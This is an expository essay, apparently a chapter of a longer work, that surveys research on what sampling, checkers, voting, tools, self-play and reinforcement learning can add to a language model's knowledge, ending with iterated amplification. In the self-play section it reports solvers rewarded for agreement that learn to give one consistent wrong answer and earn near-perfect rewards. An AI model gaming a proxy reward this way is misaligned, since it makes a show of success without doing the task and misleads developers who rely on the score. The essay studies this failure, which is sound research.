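Few facts fit the profile that Calderon and colleagues call inference without encoding. A frontier model fails to encode at most about 108 of the 2,150 facts, so even a recovery rate of 20% comes to roughly 20 facts. When the model answers correctly about one of these, it may have inferred or guessed the answer, or it may have stored the fact without the test detecting it.

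A model can sometimes work out a fact it doesn't store from other facts it does. For example, it may not store an album's release year but may know that the album came out a year after the Sydney Olympics, and that those took place in 2000. Writing down the intermediate fact can help. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer needs more capacity to follow a chain of facts in one go than to recall a single fact. If it writes down each link, it needs only about as much capacity as for a single fact. An answer derived this way is as reliable as the facts it is based on.

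More often, related facts only make an answer likely. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that remembers that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played in the 1990s. The model might guess that Oasis started at the Boardwalk, but these facts would also fit other bands and clubs. The same reasoning would give a wrong answer for a Manchester band that started somewhere unusual.

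The threshold excludes most random guesses. A model choosing among 50 equally likely answers would almost never get more than half of eight attempts right, let alone do so on four questions. But the threshold doesn't exclude a model that makes the same plausible guess every time.

The fact may also have been in the weights all along. The encoding test uses one passage from Wikipedia, but the model may have learned the fact from a news story with different wording. Thinking would then have helped the model recall the fact. A researcher who controls the training data could separate these explanations by training one model with the fact and another without it. If the second model still answers correctly, it must have inferred or guessed the answer.

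## Search, checkers and tools

Letting a model attempt a question more times makes it much more likely that at least one answer is right, but often doesn't help at all with identifying the right one.

### Coverage and selection

Suppose a model attempts a question 500 times, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of being right. The chance that all 500 fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 99.3%. Researchers call this second probability pass@500, and they call its average over a set of questions coverage. Selection means choosing one answer to return. An answer chosen at random from the 500 attempts has a 1% chance of being right, the same as a single attempt.

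The 1% has to apply to the particular question being asked. If a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, its average is also 1%, but 500 attempts at each problem solve no more problems than one attempt does. Real problem sets fall between this case and one where all problems are equally hard. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B solves competition problems from the MATH dataset an average of 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. The model solves only 61% in ten attempts because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

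Lucky guesses can raise coverage, as with the model that picked among 50 possible years. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked how much luck matters in mathematics by reading a model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, the model had written at least one sound solution.

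### Exact and imperfect checkers

A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. An exact checker accepts all right answers and no wrong ones, so the success rate with one equals coverage, which is 99.3% in the example. Multiplication is an exact checker for proposed factors, and a proof checker is one for proofs of a given statement.

Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of 500 attempts, about 5 are right and 495 wrong. The checker accepts the 5 right answers and about 5 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. More attempts would produce more accepted answers, but still only about half of them would be right.

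Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, τ the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system returns a random accepted answer, its probability of success after N attempts is

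(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the probability that the checker accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted answers that are right, and N doesn't affect it. In the example, success is about 43% after 100 attempts and 50% after 500, and it stays at 50% however many more attempts the model makes. The ceiling depends on how rare right answers are compared with the checker's mistakes:

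| Attempts that are right | Wrong answers the checker accepts | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones, provided the model can make more attempts. With a checker that rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one, the model needs 1,000 attempts instead of 500 to reach 99.3%. Iyengar analyses an AI agent that had only one attempt at each problem in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The agent fixed 32.5% of the problems on its own, but only 25.1% when another model could veto its attempt, because that model rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

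The usual checker for software is a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A faulty program can pass if the tests miss the fault. To measure how often this happens, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, took programs that passed the original tests for two sets of coding tasks and ran them on much larger suites. For some weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Such a model can't match that accuracy by retrying until a program passes, even with unlimited attempts.

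Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a faulty program that passes does harm. They gave one point for a correct program, subtracted points for a faulty one that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for computation. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard task is more likely to be faulty. When the penalty for a faulty program is larger than the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts can be zero.

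A stronger model's mistakes are harder for the tests to catch. In Iyengar's analysis of 17 models, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early, weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Weaker models' passing programs can still be less trustworthy, because that finding concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, while these percentages are the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a strong model writes correct programs 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong ones pass. About 3% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a weak model is correct 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

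### Voting without a checker

A system without a checker can sample several answers and return the most common one, but this fails when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick (*When More Sampling Hurts*, 2026) prove that for such a question, if the right answer sometimes appears, the accuracy of the vote falls towards zero with more samples, while coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, rises towards one.

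For example, a model might give the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest spread across other answers. A vote among 64 attempts would then be right about 17% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 would almost never be right. If the model still gave the right answer 30% of the time but gave no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the vote would nearly always be right.

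The gap between voting and coverage can be large. The first row below comes from Bay, who used up to 256 attempts per problem. The second comes from Yearick and the third combines figures from Iyengar, both of whom used up to 10,000.

| Model and problems | One attempt | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 (competition problems) | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K (school problems) | 77% | 87% | 100% |
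| Llama-3-8B, MATH (competition problems) | 27% | 43% | 98% |

In the first row, the vote stopped improving by about 64 attempts. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where only a minority of attempts were right but the wrong attempts were spread across many different answers.

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy even when it makes a right answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models answered each of 198 hard science questions 64 times. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the probability of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. The averages rose because the gains on the remaining questions were larger.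 Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to when the vote was right. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

When a model thinks before answering, its wrong answers can match each other more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. When the 8-billion-parameter model got two attempts at the same MATH-500 problem wrong, the wrong answers matched 51% of the time with thinking on and 38% with it off. The rate was higher with thinking in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five problem sets. But the models also made fewer mistakes when thinking, so there were fewer problems where the pattern of errors could change the result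 of a vote, which picks the most common answer. On MATH-500, voting captured about a quarter of the available improvement with thinking on or off. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help, and none of the 280 combinations of method, model and problem set tested reliably beat a plain vote.

More attempts can also lower a model's score by leaving less computation for each one. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that in a mathematics contest with a five-hour limit, gpt-oss-20b's score fell from 31 with 8 attempts per problem to 26 with 32. Messages between models also leave fewer tokens for reasoning, because reading them uses tokens. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) fixed the total number of tokens for reading and reasoning. Independent voting did at least as well as discussion in 93% of 980 settings, but its advantage nearly disappeared when that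 total was large.

### Models as checkers

Another way to choose is best-of-n selection, in which the system draws n answers and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a trained verifier on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. On puzzles where some of a model's 32 attempts were right and some wrong, majority voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the verifier. Countdown doesn't require a learned verifier, though, because a few lines of code can check the arithmetic exactly.

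Results on other problems are less consistent. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of another model's answers. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised these figures to 96% and 53%, but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

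Majority voting amplifies whatever most judges already believe. If nine judges decide independently, their majority accepts a wrong answer 73% of the time when it fools each judge 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time when it fools each judge 40% of the time. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, enough of the wrong answers fooled each judge less than half the time for voting to help. Using nine verdicts instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised overall success by 4.8 points when the judges had 64 candidates to choose from.

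The best scoring method on one set of questions can be among the worst on another. Iyengar also tried a score that combines the judges with other scoring models. The top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the answer selected by judges. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, less often than the answer selected using a single judge's verdict. A developer can find the method that suits a task by testing each one on a small sample of questions with known answers, but those answers are external information.

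A judge that overrules a majority vote can correct a wrong answer or change a right answer to a wrong one, so *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these "rescues" and "regressions" separately. Having a second model overrule the first can help if the first is weaker, but the paper doesn't show that this works better than using the more accurate model for everything.

### Where the selecting information comes from

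A proof checker only computes, so it can help a model find what follows from the knowledge it already has, but it can't supply knowledge that doesn't follow from it. The same is true of a test suite if the tests are in the prompt. If a user wrote the tests and the model can't see them, the model also learns something from a failed test about what the user wants, and this may not follow from anything it already knows.

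Running code can reveal facts too. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that calls a function named read_jsonl from the data library pandas. The name is plausible, but pandas has no such function. A model can't work this out by reasoning alone, because the library's developers could easily have included one. A model that doesn't know can find out by running the line and reading the error message.

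Experiments, measurements and documents can supply knowledge a model lacks because what they show depends on the facts in question. In the election example, if two candidates were equally likely to win, the model is missing exactly one bit of information. It can get that bit from an official count, but not from naming both candidates.

A model that judges its own answers uses the same weights and prompt that produced them. Judging can still help, because a model may recognise an answer that it rarely produces, just as models did better on multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that even on problems where at most 10% of a model's attempts were right, the right ones almost always followed valid reasoning, which a judge could check. Yet the voting and scoring methods in that study stopped improving at around 100 samples, while coverage eventually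 passed 95%.

The judge may share the misconception behind a wrong answer and so fail to catch it. Zenil and colleagues argue that models now generate proposals so easily that deciding which to keep has become the bottleneck. They warn that if one family of models both makes and judges the proposals, better scores may reflect growing agreement within the family rather than growing competence.

### Tools that compute and tools that observe

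The chain rule from the proof of the data processing inequality shows what a tool can add. Let S be everything the model holds, meaning its weights and prompt, and let O be what the tool returns. Then

I(X;S,O) = I(X;S) + I(X;O|S).

The first term is the information about X that the model already holds. The second is the information that the observation adds for an ideal reasoner that holds S. If what the model then writes depends on X only through S and O, it can't carry more information about X than the sum of the two terms.

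The second term is zero when the tool only computes. If a model writes a program to factor 55,409,243 and runs it, the program and the number fully determine the output. The tool still helps because it avoids the mistakes that build up when a model writes out a long calculation.

The second term is also zero if a search returns only what the model has already stored, even though the model may not have been able to recall it. The term can also be larger than the information the observation gives on its own. Suppose that X is again whether two fair coins match, S is the first coin and O is the second. Neither coin alone gives any information about X, but a reasoner that already knows the first coin gains one full bit about X from seeing the second. Background knowledge can make a document informative in the same way, as when a doctor learns more from a scan than a patient does.

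Web search most clearly helps with facts that are newer than the model. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. On direct questions, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 23.3% of the time without search and 93.5% with it, though the second figure leaves out questions the model declined to answer. For other models, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, found that turning search off lowered accuracy on recent news by 17 to 74.5 percentage points. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested commercial chatbots on news as it emerged and found that they were right 51–61% of the time without search, perhaps partly through lucky guesses, and 89–97% with it.

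Search helps less when a question requires more than finding facts. *LiveNewsBench* notes that search raised GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, only from 24.8% to 30.7%. Many of those questions need expert reasoning, and no web page states their answers.

Fan and colleagues measured thinking and search on the same task. Models answered questions about law, medicine, research and programming over several turns, usually with citations. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it, or if code used something that didn't exist. The hallucination rates were:

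| Model | Neither | Thinking | Web search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% | – | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | – | 30.2% | – |

For GPT-5.2, thinking removed 5 points and search removed a further 15.6. Some of the gain from search probably came from better recall rather than new facts, since the researchers chose papers and guidelines old enough for the models to have seen in training. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) likewise finds that search generally helps models detect and correct false claims more than switching on reasoning does.

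Even with search, about a third of the claims from both models in the table were unsupported. The chain rule describes an ideal reasoner, but a model may fail to use what its tools return. In one of Walters and colleagues' tests in August 2026, Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed the claim, which was five months out of date. Across seven model configurations, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model read only the excerpts in the search results, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it.

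Even models that read the right page sometimes repeat the old fact. Walters and colleagues looked inside three models that had a footballer's current page in the prompt, along with a false statement naming the old club. In some failures, the page influenced the model's computation without changing its answer. The new club ranked higher than the old one in the intermediate layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few.

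### Choosing what to observe

Thinking can change which observation a model makes, though not what a given observation reveals to an ideal reasoner. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 blood samples and knows that exactly one contains a virus. Each sample is equally likely to be the infected one, so the laboratory lacks 10 bits of information. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. Alternatively, the laboratory can mix drops from half the remaining samples and test the mixture, which shows which half contains the virus. Each test then halves the number of candidates, so ten tests are enough, provided that the test can still detect the virus when diluted.

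The two plans use the same equipment and differ only in the thought behind them. A test of mixed samples is equally likely to come back positive or negative, so it gives one bit of information. The first test of a single sample almost always comes back negative and gives about 0.011 bits on average. A model that works out the better plan before it starts will know far more after ten tests than one that doesn't. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the new information comes from the blood and not from the planning.

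Choosing a search query works in much the same way, although the possible queries are harder to list. In the PayPal example, Luna's query included Chriss's name, covered only the company's website, and returned an old article. A search for news of a change in chief executive would have been more likely to expose the error. A model can come up with such a query without knowing the answer, by working out what a search would probably find if the claim were false.

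Even with the best plan, the laboratory needs at least ten tests on average to identify the infected sample with certainty, because a yes-or-no result carries at most one bit. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, it carries at most 0.53 bits, and the laboratory needs roughly 19 tests or more to be almost sure.

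## Self-play and training on a model's own answers

A model carries none of the benefit of searching, checking or running code over to the next question unless someone trains it on the results. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, shows how far such training can go. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Its success doesn't contradict the theorem that a closed loop adds no information, although it appears to.

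### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random weights, so at first its suggestions are worthless. The program then repeats these steps:

1. The network proposes moves for the current position by giving each one a probability.
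2. A tree search improves on the proposal. It explores about 800 lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, but also trying neglected ones. At the end of each line, the network's forecast counts for or against the moves that led there.
3. The program plays a move, usually one that the search explored a lot, and goes on to the next position.
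4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its forecasts come closer to the actual result.

If the search spent a share π(a) of its effort on move a, and the network gave that move the probability p(a), training reduces

(z − v)² + Σ π(a) log(1/p(a)),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The next search then starts from better proposals and forecasts.

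A simpler game shows how knowledge builds up. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With three or fewer left, even a short search finds the win, because the player can take them all. Once the network has learned this, a search from four counters finds that every move leaves the opponent in a winning position, so four is a losing position. Five, six and seven are then winning positions, because the player can leave four. In this way, the network could learn to leave a multiple of four whenever possible, although that strategy isn't stated in the rules.

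The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so training gave AlphaZero no information about chess in Shannon's sense. Finzi and colleagues point out that algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, leads to the same odd conclusion. The rules and the training program are short, and together with a random seed they determine the megabytes of numbers in the finished network. But for anyone with limited computation, having the rules and the program is very different from having the trained network, which took thousands of hours on specialised chips to produce. The rules imply which moves are good, the search uses a lot of computation to work some of this out, and the network stores the results in a form that takes one forward pass to use.

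The network doesn't learn everything the search finds. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go, was rated nearly 5,200 with search and about 3,050 without it. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

Self-play works this well because the rules of a game settle every result. Suppose instead that a program learns to drive by practising with copies of itself in a simulator that doesn't specify a side of the road. The copies may soon agree on a side, but they have only an even chance of choosing the one people use in a given country. Practice can't supply the one bit of information they lack. Similarly, two copies of a model can argue at length about an open question, such as whether a new drug is safe, with nothing to show which is right.

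### Language models that set their own tasks

In self-play for language models, a single model plays two roles under different prompts. As proposer it writes a task, and as solver it attempts the task several times. Reinforcement learning rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for tasks that are difficult for the solver. If the tasks are programs, a computer can run them to find the right answers. In other subjects, training often has to treat the model's own most common answer as correct.

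*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this training tends to stall when it uses only the model. First, a model that trains on its own wrong answers becomes more likely to repeat them, so errors compound. In R-Zero, an earlier system of this kind, the accuracy of the answers the model trained on fell from 79% to 63%, and performance declined after three or four rounds. Second, the proposer knows only what the solver knows, so it struggles to set challenging tasks and drifts towards simple, repetitive ones.

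Shared knowledge is less of an obstacle when a task is easier to set than to solve. A proposer can multiply 6,997 by 7,919 and ask for the factors of the result. The solver has the same weights but has to search for those factors. Finzi and colleagues quote a similar example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but the reader has to work out the murderer from the clues.

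In a related experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from tables that give the probability of each symbol following another. They trained a model on the sequences but showed it only part of each table. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence itself. The program that generated the data never had to do this. So a model can learn a skill from data even if whatever produced the data lacked that skill.

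Few subjects have tasks with this structure, so Liu and colleagues use documents. Their proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver makes eight attempts to answer it without seeing the passage. The proposer's reward is highest, at 1, when four attempts are right, and falls to 0.82 for two and 0.04 for none. Given a passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon, an early version of the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. A later version asked how far away a star would have to be for a planet's moon to cover it exactly.

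The table gives average scores on 11 sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. Absolute Zero uses self-play on programs, which a computer runs.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0% | 46.3% | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5% | 29.9% | 29.4% | 32.4% |

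SPICE did best throughout, but self-play without documents also helped. On Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues' own method scored 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. About 60% of the improvement therefore needed no documents.

It is also hard to tell whether the documents taught the models facts or gave them more varied practice. Qwen3-4B averaged 53.4% on mathematics and 29.8% on general reasoning with mathematical documents alone, compared with 44.4% and 37.0% with general documents alone. Either practice in a subject or new facts could explain this difference. The solver's rewards, at least, are a slow way to teach facts, because each reward shows only whether an answer matched the passage, which is at most one bit of information. If all eight attempts are wrong, training has no right answer to reinforce.

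*SPARK* (Park, Kim and Choi, 2026) replaces the passages with a graph linking claims, figures and tables across scientific papers, so the proposer can set questions that combine several links. The model's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 63.7% on test questions with one link and from 51.8% to 60.3% on those with three.

### Filtering the tasks

A checker can reject bad tasks as well as bad answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied these two roles separately. Their proposer writes a short Python program, and the solver predicts what it prints. A filter admits a program to the training set only if it runs and prints the same thing twice. The solver's reward depends either on the true output or only on how many of its 16 attempts agree. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, and the researchers judge failure by comparing the solver's answer with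 either the true output or the output the proposer claims.

They repeated the experiment with a tiny language for whole-number arithmetic, in which every valid program has exactly one output. The model's accuracy before training was about 14% on Python and 53% on the tiny language. Afterwards it was:

| Proposer scored against | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
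| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, a Python solver reached 67% even though its answers were never checked against correct ones during training. Rewarding agreement trains the solver toward its most common answer, which helps as long as that answer is usually right.

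Without the filter, every Python run collapsed. A solver rewarded for agreement can earn the maximum by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, these solvers had nearly perfect rewards and almost no right answers. Solvers rewarded for the true output failed because their training set filled up with programs whose output changes from one run to the next, which left no stable right answer to learn.

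Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested can make up for a missing filter. That is true of Python, but in the tiny language, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed close to their starting accuracy even without a filter. Part of the filter's purpose is to remove ambiguous programs, which the tiny language can't produce.

Giving the proposer better information can speed up collapse. With the filter off and a Python solver rewarded for agreement, training collapsed faster when the proposer's score depended on true outputs than when it depended on the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues explain that a proposer with access to true outputs writes cleaner programs. The solver's sixteen attempts at a clean program agree more often than its attempts at a muddled one, so it learns sooner that agreement is rewarded, and it is rewarded equally for shared mistakes and shared right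 answers.

This explanation is plausible, but the finding is narrow. Both Python runs ended near zero, so the proposer affected only how fast they collapsed. In the tiny language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the other run. With the filter on, the same combination of rewards did well in both languages.

A filter that misses some faulty programs can do damage that is hard to notice. In runs where neither role had access to true outputs, Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the faulty programs through. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test programs barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% at 20%, but only 0.4% at 40%. Even then, the average over a broader set of tests remained slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average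 would have missed the drop in test accuracy.

Learning eventually stops even with a strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training set, and progress stopped once the solver had learned what it could from the programs already there. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

### The gap between solving and checking

A model can improve by training on the best of its own answers only if it can tell which ones are best. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) take this idea from earlier work by Song and others and express it in equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. A language model acts as the solver when it gives one answer, and as the verifier when it draws several answers, scores them and selects one. Training on the selected answers brings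 the solver's capability closer to the verifier's, and improvement slows as the gap closes.

Let Uₛ be the solver's average uncertainty about its answers, measured by how improbable the model finds them, and let Uᵥ be the same quantity for the selected answers. Lower values are better. With G = Uₛ − Uᵥ for the gap, the model is

dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b), dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b),

where α is larger than β, so the solver improves faster than the verifier. If G starts at G₀, it shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and the solver's uncertainty falls by a total of

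α(G₀ − b/k)/(α − β).

For example, suppose the solver starts at 10 and the verifier at 8, with b = 0. If the verifier never improves, the solver stops at 8. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, they meet at 6.

Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten rounds of training, in which Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, went from 30.3% to 45.1% on the competition problems it practised on. The match was close, but many processes that level off would fit such a curve. The formula also implies that, with the other numbers unchanged, a solver that starts worse, at 12 instead of 10, ends better, at 4 instead of 6. This looks like a sign that the equations don't hold far from the data, though Sun and colleagues take it as support for the idea that the gap drives improvement.

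A more serious problem is that Uₛ measures confidence rather than accuracy. In the *Survive or Collapse* runs that collapsed when rewarded for agreement, the solver's answers became almost perfectly consistent but almost all wrong, so a measure of uncertainty would have wrongly indicated progress.

In this framework, outside data helps by improving the verifier. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On the competition problems, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60%, this raised final accuracy by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On school problems, where both models had already reached almost 89% by themselves and DeepSeek-V3 scored 91%, its answers changed their results by +0.1 and −0.8 points. Whether the outside answers came early or late in training made little difference.

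AlphaZero can improve further because it checks its network's judgments with a search, whose lines of play eventually reach positions where the rules decide the result. Improving the network also improves the search, and the results of finished games correct forecasts that are confident but wrong.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Most reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is simpler than self-play. People supply the problems and a checker marks the model's answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably.

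Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models, known as base models, caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

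For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to about 48%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has a 23% chance of solving the harder one.

Yue and colleagues also found that, on a 2024 mathematics contest, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that the training favours lines of reasoning the model already had and loses some others. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole curve, as expected if the stronger model supplies something new.

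In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. They count an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on two mathematics contests for every number of attempts up to 1,024. It showed little advantage on two easier problem sets, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and no advantage on Minerva.

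The reply is only partly convincing. Another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged the reasoning, because people couldn't read so many solutions. Accepting bad reasoning too easily would mostly help the base model, so that can't explain the result. But the judge may have rejected base-model solutions that were sound but untidy. Yue and colleagues also found the same crossing in programming, where luck is an unlikely explanation because a guess will rarely pass a whole set of tests. When they read solutions to contest problems that the models rarely solved, they found sound reasoning from the base model on five of six problems and from the trained model on four of six.

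Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more common, provided that sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose that 20% of attempts are sound, and that sound attempts give the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts earn 0.64 more than this on average and unsound ones 0.16 less, so training shifts the model towards sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues could accept this, because the theorem shows only that training makes sound attempts more frequent when the model already produces some.

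Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making a model more reliable at single steps can give it a new skill. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises this to about 17%. To test this, they invented four systems of symbols with their own rules of calculation, trained models only on single steps, and tested them on problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that the base models failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some of the single steps they had already mastered.

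Failing 128 times doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, however. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 about 73% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues could say that the model had the ability all along.

If any chance of success above zero counted as an ability, though, training could never add a new ability. Yue and colleagues themselves note that a program choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. AlphaZero's network also chose moves more or less at random before training, and nobody would say it could play chess then. Yet in a game with 40 moves to make and about 30 options each time, it had about a 1 in 10⁵⁹ chance of playing exactly the moves it would choose after training.

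A test of new ability therefore needs a generous limit on the number of attempts. A trained model would provide strong evidence if it regularly solved problems that its base model failed even with more attempts than the whole training run had used. An exact checker should mark the answers, and the problems should be newer than the training data, so that neither luck nor memory can explain the result. Wang and colleagues allowed 128 attempts, far fewer than the about 100,000 answers used in their training.

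These experiments also used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The AI proofs of 2026 show that much stronger systems can solve problems nobody had solved, but they don't show how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning. To find out, a laboratory would have to give the same problems to the version of the model from before that training.

Such a test is most likely to find new ability on long problems. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 29 billion attempts. If training on single steps raised its accuracy on each step to 99%, it would solve the whole problem 82% of the time.

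## Amplification: giving the overseer more thinking

The rules of chess determine who won a game, but there is no such test for which of two plans for a city's public transport is better. A person may judge the plans poorly, and seeing how each works in practice could take ten years. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose to improve the person's judgement with more thinking, most of it done by the model being trained.

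### How iterated amplification works

In iterated amplification, a person receives a question, such as which transport plan is better, and asks a model M several subquestions, such as which plan would cost less to maintain, before answering the original question. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering with access to M in this way. M is then trained to give the answers that Amp(M) gave, and the person repeats the process with the improved M.

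At first M's answers are random, so M can learn only what the person can answer alone. Once M gives those answers reliably, the person can split slightly harder questions into parts that M can handle. M then learns to answer the harder questions directly too. One person would be too slow to produce all the training data, so a second model learns to imitate the person's subquestions and final answers.

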